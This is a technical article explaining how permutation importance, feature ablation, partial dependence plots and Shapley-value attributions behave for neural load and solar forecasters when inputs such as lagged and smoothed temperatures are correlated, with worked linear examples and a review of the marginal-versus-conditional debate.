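# Permutation importance and partial dependence plots for neural forecasters with correlated inputs

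## Neural forecasters and three ways of explaining them

Permutation importance and the partial dependence plot are two widely used ways of describing how a trained prediction model responds to its inputs. Permutation importance is the rise in the model's error after an analyst shuffles one input's values across the data. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average prediction as one input takes each value in turn while the others keep their observed values. Both methods date from papers published in 2001, and an analyst can apply them by running the model, without access to its internals. This makes them attractive for neural forecasters, the networks that grid operators, plant owners and others train to predict a quantity over the coming hours or days from its past values. A third method, feature ablation, is simpler still. The analyst replaces an input with a fixed value,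 such as zero, and records what changes.

All of these operations change one part of the input and hold the rest fixed, but forecasting inputs rarely vary separately. For example, this morning's temperature, last night's temperature and last week's average rise and fall together. Statisticians have questioned since at least 2007 how far to trust the results when inputs are correlated.

### What a forecaster takes in and gives out

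Forecasting next-day electricity load, the hourly demand on a power grid, is one example. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) compares forecasters on data from New England and the Mid-Atlantic region. At 10:00 each morning, the forecaster predicts the load for each of the 24 hours of the following day, 15 to 38 hours ahead. The neural networks in that comparison take as inputs the latest 168 hourly loads and temperatures (one week), the next day's weather and some calendar terms.

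The week of past values is the input window. Each series in it is a channel, so load is one channel and temperature another. A value's lag is how many steps back in time it lies. Here lag 1 is the last hour before the forecast is issued, and lag 168 is the oldest hour in the window. The horizon is the future period the forecaster must predict, in this case 24 hours. For 15:00 on the target day, the most recent load at the same time of day is two days old, because 15:00 on the day of issue has not yet happened.

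The building forecaster in *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* (2026) also has a 168-hour window and a 24-hour horizon, but its past channels are electricity, heating and hot-water consumption. It uses the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that Lim, Arık and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019). The network's design separates fixed attributes (which building this is), inputs with known future values (tomorrow's weekday) and series observed only up to the present.

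Let $i$ index the samples, where each sample is one occasion on which the forecaster makes a forecast. Let $x_i$ be all the inputs to the forecaster for sample $i$, and let $Y_i=(y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,H})$ be the values that later occur over a horizon of $H$ steps. The forecaster is a function $f$, and $f(x_i)$ is its forecast of $Y_i$. Training adjusts the network's weights until $f(x_i)$ is close to $Y_i$ on past data. The methods below are all applied after training, with $f$ held fixed.

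### Why the inputs move together

The most obvious reason the inputs are correlated is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. For a series $z$, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\rho(k)=\mathrm{Corr}(z_t,z_{t-k})$. Load at 09:00 is close to load at 08:00, and it resembles load at 09:00 the day before and a week earlier. A 168-hour window therefore contains far less information than 168 independent values would.

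Channels also overlap with one another. The New England data in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) pair air temperature with dew point, and the Californian data include temperatures from five regions of the state. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) gives its forecasters feels-like temperature, dew point and relative humidity together. In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap for a solar plant in Porto and found that the hourly mean of forecast sunlight correlates at 0.96 with the instantaneous value and at 0.81 with the sunlight a cloudless sky would give. Some channels overlap by construction. In *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons*, Ali, Sadykov and colleagues (2026) forecast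 radiation storms from satellite counts of electrons. Three of their channels count electrons above roughly 0.6, 2 and 4 MeV, so every electron in the last count is also in the other two.

Calendar inputs add further correlation. For a university building, *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) lists the hour and the weekday, each as both a number and a sine and cosine pair, along with flags for the work week, weekends and holidays. These inputs overlap with each other, and they also track the weather and the load, which have daily and yearly cycles.

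Smoothing inputs before training also creates correlation. Buildings warm and cool slowly, so load follows temperature with a delay, and forecasters commonly capture this by averaging the input over neighbouring time steps. If daily temperatures were independent, seven-day means on consecutive days would still share six of their seven terms, and their correlation would be $6/7\approx 0.86$. Real temperatures persist from day to day, which makes the correlation higher.

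Nikseresht's smoothed inputs reach further back. Each has the form $F_t=\sum_{n\ge 0} w_n u_{t-n}$, where $u$ is how far the temperature lies below 15.5 °C or above 18.5 °C. In one worked example the weights are $\tfrac12,\tfrac18,\tfrac1{16},\tfrac5{128},\dots$, and 19.6% of the total weight falls on hours more than seven steps back, compared with 0.4% for ordinary exponential smoothing with the same weight on the current hour. One component of the model takes in temperature, dew point, two of these smoothed series and a smoothed temperature, so four of its five weather inputs come from the same temperature record. One cold night may affect a forecast through several lags of temperature, the smoothed series, dew point and the load itself.

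### Ablation, shuffling and plotting

Let $j$ stand for the part of the input under study, which may be a single number or a larger block. Write $x_{i,j}$ for its value in sample $i$ and $x_{i,-j}$ for the rest of the input, so that the forecast is $f(x_{i,j},x_{i,-j})$. Let $\ell$ be a measure of error, such as squared error averaged over the horizon.

Feature ablation puts a fixed value $a$ in place of $x_{i,j}$ in every sample and compares errors:

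$$A_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(Y_i,f(a,x_{i,-j})\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(Y_i,f(x_i)\big).$$

Some analysts instead average the size of the change in the forecast, $|f(a,x_{i,-j})-f(x_i)|$, which doesn't require observed outcomes. The idea has no single inventor, and modellers in the late 1990s were already adding noise to the inputs of neural networks to see how much accuracy fell.

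Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced shuffling as a way to measure a variable's importance in a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data, which leaves out some examples. For each tree, Breiman shuffled one variable's values among the left-out examples, ran them down the tree, and recorded its votes. He then compared the majority vote for each example with its true class and reported the percentage increase in misclassification. The procedure doesn't depend on trees, so it can be generalized to other models.

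1. Compute the forecaster's error on a test set.
2. Draw a random reordering $\pi$ of the samples, and give sample $i$ the value of input $j$ that belongs to sample $\pi(i)$. Leave all other inputs and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the forecaster on the altered samples and compute the error again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $R$ reorderings, average, and subtract the original error.

As a formula,

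$$\mathrm{PI}_j=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(Y_i,f(x_{\pi_r(i),j},x_{i,-j})\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(Y_i,f(x_i)\big).$$

Shuffling an input keeps its overall distribution, so the same temperatures occur as often as before but on different days. The importance has the same units as the error $\ell$, so if the error rises from 0.40 to 0.70 GW, the importance is 0.30 GW.

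Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the recipe into a quantity with a precise definition, which they call model reliance. They take two independent samples, give one of them the other's value of input $j$, and define $e_{\text{switch}}$ as the expected error that results. Model reliance is the ratio of $e_{\text{switch}}$ to the ordinary expected error $e_{\text{orig}}$, though they allow the difference as an alternative. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the input costs nothing, and 2 means that it doubles the error. To estimate $e_{\text{switch}}$ they average over every possible pairing rather than one random shuffle:

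$$\hat e_{\text{switch}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k\ne i}\ell\big(Y_i,f(x_{k,j},x_{i,-j})\big).$$

For a year of daily forecasts, pairing each day with every other day takes $365\times364=132{,}860$ runs of the forecaster per input, against 365 for a single shuffle. Fisher and colleagues also offer a version that needs far fewer runs, which splits the sample in half and exchanges values between the halves. If the year is in calendar order, this pairs each day with one about six months away, so an analyst would want to randomize the order of the days first.

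The partial dependence plot comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*. It replaces the single score by a curve:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(v,x_{i,-j}).$$

To draw a partial dependence plot, we choose a grid of values $v$ for input $j$, say temperatures from −10 to 35 °C. For each grid value, we set input $j$ to $v$ in every sample, run the forecaster on all of them, and average the forecasts. We then join the averages into a line. Each grid value requires one pass over the data, so twenty values on a year of daily forecasts take 7,300 runs. Friedman recommended the plot for any "black box" method and named neural networks first among his examples. He also stated that the average is a good summary when the shape of the dependence on input $j$ does not change much with the values of the other inputs. If the contribution of $j$ adds to that of the rest, or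 multiplies it, the curve captures the dependence completely.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, dealt with the cases where the shape does change. They skip the averaging and draw one line per sample, the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve $\mathrm{ICE}_{i,j}(v)=f(v,x_{i,-j})$. The PDP is the average of these lines. Their leading example generates data from

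$$Y=0.2X_1-5X_2+10X_2\,\mathbf 1[X_3\ge 0]+\varepsilon,$$

with all three inputs uniform between −1 and 1 and independent. Where $X_3$ is negative the outcome falls with $X_2$ at slope −5; elsewhere it rises at slope +5. They fitted a boosted-tree model to 1,000 such points. The PDP for $X_2$ came out nearly flat, because the two halves cancel, while the ICE curves formed a clear cross. When the curves start at very different heights, a centred version subtracts from each one its own value at a chosen point $v^*$, so that all of them begin at zero and only the differences in shape remain.

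In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) call permutation importance, PDPs and ICE curves "permute-and-predict" methods. All three change input values and rerun the model without retraining it.

### The choices that forecasting adds

Unlike a table of house prices, a 168-hour window has no obvious unit that counts as "one input", so the analyst has to choose one. *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP* (2025) shuffles single lags and single calendar terms in the inputs to a tree-based forecaster of monthly airline passengers. It finds that the passenger counts from one and twelve months earlier rank near the top, along with the sine and cosine of the month. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025) argue that the total contribution of interest rates over all lags is often more meaningful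 than that of the rate five months ago, and they describe methods that treat a variable's whole history as one unit.

Ali and colleagues do this with permutation importance. In their formula, sample $i$ receives a channel's complete time series from sample $\pi(i)$, which is called a donor swap. Because the series is real, its internal autocorrelation is preserved, but the swap breaks the channel's link to the outcome and to the other channels. Moving several channels together from the same donor preserves the links among them. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) does this and finds that the size of the group makes a large difference. On an electricity data set with a horizon of 192 steps, swapping a selected subset of channels raised the squared error by 1.0%, swapping a matched random subset raised it by 0.7%, and swapping every channel except the target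 raised it by 32.1%.

The analyst also chooses which samples can serve as donors. If forecasts always go out at 10:00, every input window ends at the same hour, so the daily cycle in a donor window from another day lines up with the recipient's. If forecasts go out every hour, a random donor's daily cycle may be several hours out of step. The analyst can also restrict donors to samples that resemble the recipient, which moves the method toward conditional importance.

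PDPs require the same decision about units. "Load against temperature" could mean setting one lag to 20 °C, setting every hour in the window to 20 °C, or adding a fixed number of degrees to the whole recorded week, which keeps its daily shape. These methods produce different curves, and the caption "temperature" does not distinguish them.

The next choice is which part of the forecast to score. Averaging the errors of a forecaster with $H$ outputs gives each input one importance score instead of $H$, for example 24 for a day of hourly forecasts. In the load case, the latest hours in the window probably matter more for the early hours of the next day than for its evening. *TempShap* (2026), which divides credit among inputs by a rule from game theory, keeps a separate score for each combination of input, lag and forecast step. It also defines a settling time, the smallest $h$ such that input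 rankings based on the first $h$ or more steps all agree closely with the ranking from the full horizon. If the settling time is long, a ranking from the first few hours is a poor guide to the whole day.

The error measure also matters. Ali and colleagues predict a yes-or-no event and score it by the true skill statistic, the share of real events caught minus the rate of false alarms. They report the loss of skill as a fraction of the original skill, using five reorderings per test period and taking the median over periods. Khan and colleagues use the rise in root mean square error. In a tree-based model, they find a rise of 1.80 kW for forecast sunlight and 0.25 kW for cloudless-sky sunlight.

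Ablation also requires choosing a value to represent an absent input. Forecasters usually standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A zero before that step is 0 °C, an ordinary winter reading, and a zero after it is the average temperature of the training years. Neither represents a missing thermometer. Ali and colleagues can represent absence more closely because their satellite records have gaps. They fill long gaps with the training mean and add a channel that marks, for each instrument, whether it was delivering data. For one electron detector, 18% of the time steps are missing, mostly because its record stops in October 2017. With a forecaster of this kind, the analyst can set the detector's channels to their means and leave the marker on to represent an average reading, or also switch the marker off to represent an outage.

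### Three questions behind one word

People who ask how important temperature is to a load forecast may want to know any of three things. The first is what this particular trained forecaster relies on. Fisher and colleagues call this model reliance, choosing "reliance" over "importance" for clarity. The answer applies only to that forecaster's trained weights. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different inputs, so a second network trained on the same data might rely on temperature where the first relies on recent load.

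Or they may want to know what temperature contributes that nothing else does. This is unique predictive information, and one can write it as the gap between two best possible errors:

$$U_j=\min_g \mathbb E\,\ell\big(Y,g(x_{-j})\big)-\min_f \mathbb E\,\ell\big(Y,f(x)\big),$$

where $g$ may be any forecaster that does without input $j$. Breiman already noticed that this can part company with shuffling. If two variables are identical and informative, a forest uses both about equally and shuffling either one raises the error, yet adding the second to a model that has the first gains nothing. In his diabetes data, variable 8 ranked second by shuffling. A forest using only variable 2, the top-ranked one, had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 brought it down to 29.4%.

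*EnergyBench* (2026) tests ten forecasters pretrained on large collections of time series, with and without extra inputs about the day ahead. For the seven that accept such inputs directly, the inputs cut the error by 44–51% when wind, solar, price and load are pooled. For load alone, the effect ranged from a 13% cut to a 4% increase in error, because the load history already contains the daily and weekly cycles.

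The remaining question is what would actually happen to demand if the temperature changed. Prediction does not settle this, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) show with an example in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Wet ground today helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's weather, but hosing down the street will not bring rain. Past load plays a similar role in load forecasting. If a utility cut off a district for an hour on Tuesday morning, the recorded load would drop and the forecast for Wednesday might drop too, but Wednesday's demand would be much the same as without the cut.

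Feature ablation and permutation importance keep the forecaster fixed and alter its inputs, so they appear to measure how much the forecaster relies on each input. Because the score is called "importance", readers may also take it as a measure of an input's unique information and stop collecting inputs that score low. Retraining ablation, which leaves the input out and fits the model again, tries to measure unique information more directly. Fisher and colleagues distinguish it from model reliance because it compares two models and so describes neither of them.

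PDPs and ICE curves show how the prediction changes with an input. Molnar and colleagues call this feature effect, as distinct from feature importance, which ranks inputs. They also count accumulated local effects, a curve built from small local changes in the prediction, as a feature effect method. PDPs and ICE curves describe only the model $f$, even though an upward curve of load against temperature looks like a fact about air conditioning. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance* describes its own donor swaps as "a model intervention, not a causal intervention", and the description fits these plots equally well. A causal reading of the temperature curve may be roughly right, because hot weather does increase demand for cooling. But the PDP for yesterday's load can slope upward just as smoothly, and a causal reading of that curve is wrong.

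## The mathematics of permutation importance and partial dependence under correlation

For a linear model, a few lines of algebra give the permutation importance and the PDP exactly, with or without correlated inputs. Linear models therefore help separate problems caused by correlation itself from problems caused by the flexibility of a neural network.

### Linear models

Let the forecaster be $f(x)=\hat\beta_0+\sum_k\hat\beta_k x_k$, where least squares on the available data supplies the coefficients. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, which expands the earlier paper by Hooker and Mentch, state the result as their Theorem 1. With squared error, and averaging over all reorderings of the same data,

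$$\mathrm{PI}_j=2\hat\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j),\qquad \mathrm{PD}_j(v)=C_j+\hat\beta_j v,$$

where the constant $C_j$ collects the average contributions of the other inputs. The ICE curves are parallel lines with the same slope $\hat\beta_j$. Neither formula contains a correlation.

To prove this, let $e_i=Y_i-f(x_i)$ be the error before shuffling. Shuffling gives sample $i$ the value $x_{\pi(i),j}$, so its error becomes $e_i+\hat\beta_j(x_{i,j}-x_{\pi(i),j})$. Squaring this gives $e_i^2$, a cross term, and $\hat\beta_j^2(x_{i,j}-x_{\pi(i),j})^2$. The cross term averages to zero because least-squares errors sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every input. The last term averages to $2\hat\beta_j^2\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$ because the difference between two random draws from a distribution has twice the variance of one draw.

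Feature ablation, which replaces the input with a fixed value $a$, raises the squared error by $\hat\beta_j^2[\mathrm{Var}(x_j)+(\bar x_j-a)^2]$. Suppose temperature has a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C. For the same model and data, shuffling temperature raises the squared error by $128\hat\beta_j^2$, replacing it with its mean raises it by $64\hat\beta_j^2$, and replacing it with 0 °C raises it by $164\hat\beta_j^2$.

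Hooker and colleagues point out that scoring inputs by $\hat\beta_j^2$ matches the usual reading of a regression coefficient as the change in the outcome for one unit of the input with everything else fixed. On a test set, however, the cross term $2\hat\beta_j\mathrm{Cov}(e,x_j)$ need not vanish and can push the score up or down. Correlation also makes the coefficients harder to estimate. When two inputs correlate at $\rho$, the sampling variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, a standard result in regression. At $\rho=0.96$, the correlation between two of the sunlight inputs at the Porto solar plant, that factor is 12.8. Because permutation importance squares the coefficient, this noise raises the score on average, though the effect becomes negligible with enough data.

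### Why flexible models go wrong

Shuffling one of two correlated inputs produces pairs that hardly ever occur. If both inputs are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, shuffling one multiplies the typical gap between them by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho=0.96$ the gap becomes five times as wide. About 55% of the shuffled pairs then differ by more than three standard deviations of the real gap, compared with only 0.3% of real pairs. Hooker and colleagues give the example of a medical model that takes sex and pregnancy status as inputs. Shuffling pregnancy status forces the model to make predictions for pregnant men.

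If the true relationship is linear, a linear model that is accurate where the data lie is also accurate elsewhere. A flexible model has no such guarantee, because its training error depends only on its output at the training points. Its output elsewhere depends on the type of model and on chance variation in training.

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box. Suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is strongly correlated with it. A box that covers the empty corner with low $x_1$ and high $x_2$ must also contain training points from outside that corner, which may come from the end of the data where both inputs are high. The prediction in the corner then depends on $x_2$, and shuffling $x_2$ raises the error even though $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

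For neural networks, Hooker and colleagues describe the problem as one of variance. Away from the data, separately trained networks disagree more and more. A short calculation shows why this raises the importance score. Let $f=f^*+h$, where $f^*$ is the true relationship and $h$ is the network's deviation from it, close to zero on real inputs. Write $x^\pi$ for an input after shuffling. If $h$ averages to zero over many training runs, then the expected importance is

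$$\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{PI}_j(f)]\approx \mathrm{PI}_j(f^*)+\mathbb E\,[h(x^\pi)^2].$$

The extra term is a square, so it can only increase the importance score, and it grows as shuffling moves the inputs farther from the data. For PDPs, the average curve over many networks would be right, but an analyst usually has one network, and the shape of its curve depends on that network's $h$.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that permute-and-predict methods are badly biased only when a flexible learner is trained on correlated inputs, and their simulations with forests and small networks support this. By bias they mean the difference between the score a method gives and the score the true function would get. Whether the true function's score is useful when the inputs can't move independently is a separate question, which they treat as unavoidable. It already arises in linear models, and smoothed inputs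 are a clear example.

### Two seven-day means

Let $y_t$ be a daily series of independent values with variance $s^2$, and let $a_t$ be its mean over the seven days up to $t$. Then $\mathrm{Var}(a_t)=s^2/7$, and $a_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ correlate at $6/7$, like the smoothed temperatures earlier. Suppose that the target equals today's value minus the value a week ago, and that the forecaster receives only the two means. It can still forecast perfectly, because the six shared days cancel:

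$$f=7(a_t-a_{t-1})=y_t-y_{t-7}.$$

Now shuffle $a_t$. The forecaster receives a mean $a'$ from some unrelated week, and its error is $7(a'-a_t)$. The expected squared error is

$$49\cdot 2\cdot\frac{s^2}{7}=14s^2,$$

as Theorem 1 requires for a coefficient of 7. Ablating $a_t$ to its mean gives half of that, $7s^2$. But a forecaster that ignored both inputs and always predicted zero would have an error of only $\mathrm{Var}(y_t-y_{t-7})=2s^2$. Shuffling one smoothed input makes the forecast seven times worse than having no information at all.

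| Change to the inputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Shuffle $a_t$ | $14s^2$ |
| Set $a_t$ to its mean | $7s^2$ |
| Shuffle $a_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ separately | $16s^2$ |
| Give both the values from one other day | $4s^2$ |
| Set both to their mean | $2s^2$ |

The error is so large because the forecaster depends on the difference between two nearly equal means. In the real data, neighbouring means differ by $(y_t-y_{t-7})/7$, which has a standard deviation of $0.20s$. Shuffling raises the standard deviation to $0.53s$, and the forecaster multiplies the difference by 7. When both means are shuffled together, so that they come from the same other day, the difference stays realistic and the error is only $4s^2$.

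Permutation importance also depends on how the analyst encodes the inputs. A forecaster that takes $y_t$ and $y_{t-7}$ directly can make exactly the same forecasts, and each of its inputs has importance $2s^2$. With means over $m$ days instead of seven, the same construction forecasts $y_t-y_{t-m}$ with coefficient $m$, and the importance of $a_t$ is $2ms^2$. For thirty-day means the importance is $60s^2$ instead of $14s^2$, although the variance of the target is still $2s^2$. The contrast is greater for real series that persist from day to day, because persistence increases the variance of the means.

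The PDPs for $a_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ are straight lines with slopes $+7$ and $-7$. In the data, when $a_t$ is one unit above average, $a_{t-1}$ is on average $6/7$ above, so the forecast is higher by $7(1-6/7)=1$. A reader of the PDP for $a_t$ might wrongly conclude that a week one unit warmer raises the forecast by seven units. Within two standard deviations of the mean, this PDP runs from $-5.3s$ to $+5.3s$. If the daily values are normally distributed, a forecast that extreme occurs about once in fifteen years. The ICE curves do not reveal the problem, because they are all parallel to the PDP.

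The slope of 7 has a correct interpretation. Raising $a_t$ by one unit while holding $a_{t-1}$ fixed requires raising today's value $y_t$ by seven units, and the forecast then rises by seven. The permutation importance of $14s^2$ correctly describes how this function behaves on mismatched inputs, but it is a poor guide to what $a_t$ contributes. For normally distributed values, the best forecast from $a_{t-1}$ alone has an error of $\tfrac{13}{7}s^2\approx1.86s^2$, so the unique predictive information in $a_t$ is less than a seventh of its permutation importance. A second theorem by Hooker and colleagues covers importance measures that account for the correlation.

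### Two forecasters that never disagree

In the seven-day example there is only one forecaster. When one input determines another exactly, many different forecasters can make identical forecasts on all possible data and still get different scores. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) builds such a pair. The window has two values, $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and the series always satisfies $x_2=d\,x_1$. The forecasters are

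$$f_1=b\,x_2,\qquad f_3=b\,x_2+c\,(x_2-d\,x_1).$$

The bracket in $f_3$ is zero on every input that can occur, so no test on real data could distinguish the two.

Theorem 1 gives their permutation importances, provided the errors on the data are uncorrelated with the inputs. Under $f_1$, the importance of $x_1$ is zero because $f_1$ does not use it. Under $f_3$, the coefficient of $x_1$ is $-cd$, so its importance is $2c^2d^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1)$, which can be arbitrarily large because $c$ can be any number. With $c=-b$, $f_3$ reduces to $b\,d\,x_1$, and all the importance moves from $x_2$ to $x_1$. The PDPs also differ. If $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive, the PDP of $f_3$ for $x_1$ slopes downward, even though the forecast always rises with $x_1$ in the data.

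These forecasters all have the same training error, so least squares alone doesn't determine which one is learned. The choice depends on other parts of training, commonly weight decay, a small penalty on the squares of the weights. In the linear case with $d=1$, where the two inputs are identical, a very small penalty gives $c=-b/2$, so each copy has the coefficient $b/2$. Each copy then has a quarter of the importance a single input would have. With $m$ copies, the fraction is $1/m^2$. Correlation can therefore lower permutation importance as well as raise it, and if an input channel appears in seven nearly identical versions, each may seem negligible.

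The paper tests eight existing explanation methods on the pair. It adds a forecaster $f_2=b\,x_2+c\,x_1$ for a series in which $x_2$ is $d\,x_1$ plus random noise, so that $x_1$ matters in its own right. By the paper's criteria, a method should give $x_1$ a score of zero under $f_1$ and $f_3$ and a score above zero under $f_2$. Four of the methods are based on SHAP, which divides a forecast among the inputs using a rule from game theory, or on similar perturbation schemes. The other four use the gradient, the rate at which the forecast changes with each input.

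| Method | Type | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | perturbation | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | perturbation | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | perturbation | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | perturbation | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency | gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | gradient | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
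| SmoothGrad | gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All eight methods give $x_1$ a positive score under $f_3$. Permutation importance would behave like KernelSHAP. Saliency is the absolute value of the gradient, so its scores imply that $c$ and $d$ both have absolute value 0.5. With those values, the permutation importance of $x_1$ is 0 under $f_1$, $0.5\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1)$ under $f_2$ and $0.125\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1)$ under $f_3$. Three further methods, which replace an input with a value that fits the rest of the series, give $x_1$ a score of zero under $f_3$. Their drawback is that they also give $x_1$ scores of only 0.00, 0.00 and 0.01 under $f_2$, which uses it directly.

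Under $f_1$, only versions of SHAP that account for the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ give $x_1$ a non-zero value, because versions that ignore it always give zero to an input the model doesn't use. The paper's theoretical claim that every version gives $x_1$ a non-zero value is therefore too broad, and its own table shows a KernelSHAP value of 0.00.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove a general form of the same result. They call an explanation stable if models with nearly equal predictions on the data get nearly equal explanations. Methods that break the correlation among inputs can be unstable or may not give a well-defined answer. For example, let $x_2=d\,x_1+\eta$, where the noise $\eta$ has a tiny standard deviation $\tau$, and set $c=1/\sqrt\tau$.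 The forecasts of $f_1$ and $f_3$ then differ by about $\sqrt\tau$, which shrinks to zero with $\tau$, but the importance of $x_1$ under $f_3$ is $2d^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1)/\tau$, which grows without limit. Miroshnikov and colleagues note that when organisations periodically retrain their models, the explanations may change a lot even if the predictions barely do.

### True to the model or true to the data

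The 2026 paper counts a positive score under $f_3$ as a mistake. Many researchers would say the score is correct, because $f_3$ does use $x_1$. They have debated this mostly for Shapley values, the rule behind SHAP, but the same argument applies to permutation importance and PDPs.

A Shapley value is an input's average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which one might reveal the inputs. To compute it, one must define the prediction when only a set $S$ of inputs is known. There are two main candidates:

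$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb E\,[f(x_S,X_{-S})],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S].$$

The marginal version fills in the unknown inputs at random, regardless of the known ones. The conditional version fills them in with values plausible given the known ones. The two agree when the inputs are independent. When $S$ contains only input $j$, the marginal version equals the PDP at $x_j$.

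Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version of Shapley values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their simplest example is the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. The conditional version gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of $x_1/2-1/4$. When both inputs are 1, each gets a quarter, even though the function does not depend on $x_2$. The marginal version gives $x_2$ zero.

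Defenders of the marginal expectation distinguish a feature of the world from the number fed into the algorithm. Yesterday's temperature and today's temperature have a common history that no one can change, but the two numbers in the computer's memory are separate, and anyone can change one without the other. Since those numbers cause the algorithm's output, asking what the output would be if one of them changed is a well-posed causal question. The marginal expectation answers it without requiring any knowledge of the weather. On this view, $f_1$ and $f_3$ are different algorithms that happen to agree on past data, and a good explanation should reveal the difference.

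Janzing and colleagues also test the two versions on linear functions with 3 and 10 simulated inputs, and on linear models fitted to smartphone motion data. The marginal version comes much closer to the correct contribution, $\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb E X_j)$. But that formula is itself the marginal answer for a linear function, so the test assumes its conclusion. Linear functions also extrapolate perfectly, so the test can't detect the main problem with the marginal version, which is that it depends on a flexible model's output where the model has no training data.

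Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each. In the first, a model predicts whether borrowers will default, and an applicant wants to know what to change to get a loan from that model. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by both versions and set up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking includes some features that the model doesn't use.

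Their second example used real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and generated an artificial drug response from the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking found more of the true genes at every point in the list. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory, who doesn't care which member of a correlated group the lasso happened to keep. The marginal ranking's disadvantage was smaller with an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight over correlated inputs.

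The first example transfers less easily to forecasting than it may seem, because a load forecaster has no applicants seeking a different forecast. But correlated inputs can still diverge in operation. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from two weather stations and one station fails, $f_1$ and $f_3$ can give very different forecasts, and the operator would want to know beforehand. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, make a related point with the function $\beta(X_1+X_2)$, where the two inputs have a strong negative correlation and nearly cancel. A method that divides the variance of the predictions between the inputs would score both near zero, although both affect the outcome and would do so visibly if someone later controlled them separately. Zhu and Apley therefore want the importance of an input in a linear model to be $\beta_j^2$ (for inputs of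 unit variance) whatever the correlation. They also reject measuring importance by shuffling, because it requires extrapolation.

Apart from its sign, their example has the same structure as the two seven-day means, but the argument is weaker for the means. Two weather stations can fail separately, whereas two means of one series share six of their seven days by construction, so only a software bug or a corrupted record could separate them. The same holds for the hour of the day and its sine and cosine, and for electron counts above 0.6 and 2 MeV from a working detector. For inputs like these, a large marginal score describes a situation that will almost never arise.

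*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, following the effects of a change through an assumed causal graph of the real-world features. If yesterday's temperature influences today's, then setting yesterday's higher also raises today's, and yesterday's temperature gets credit for both effects. If two inputs are correlated only because of a common cause, the result is the same as in the marginal version. This suits time series in one respect, because later values can't influence earlier ones, so the causal direction is often clear. But the analyst has to supply the graph, and a load forecaster's inputs include weather, past load and calendar terms with many links among them.

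The disagreement continues. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask authors to report which version they used. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every missing input independently, which produces even more impossible combinations than the ordinary marginal version. A clear explanation may therefore still describe the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur.

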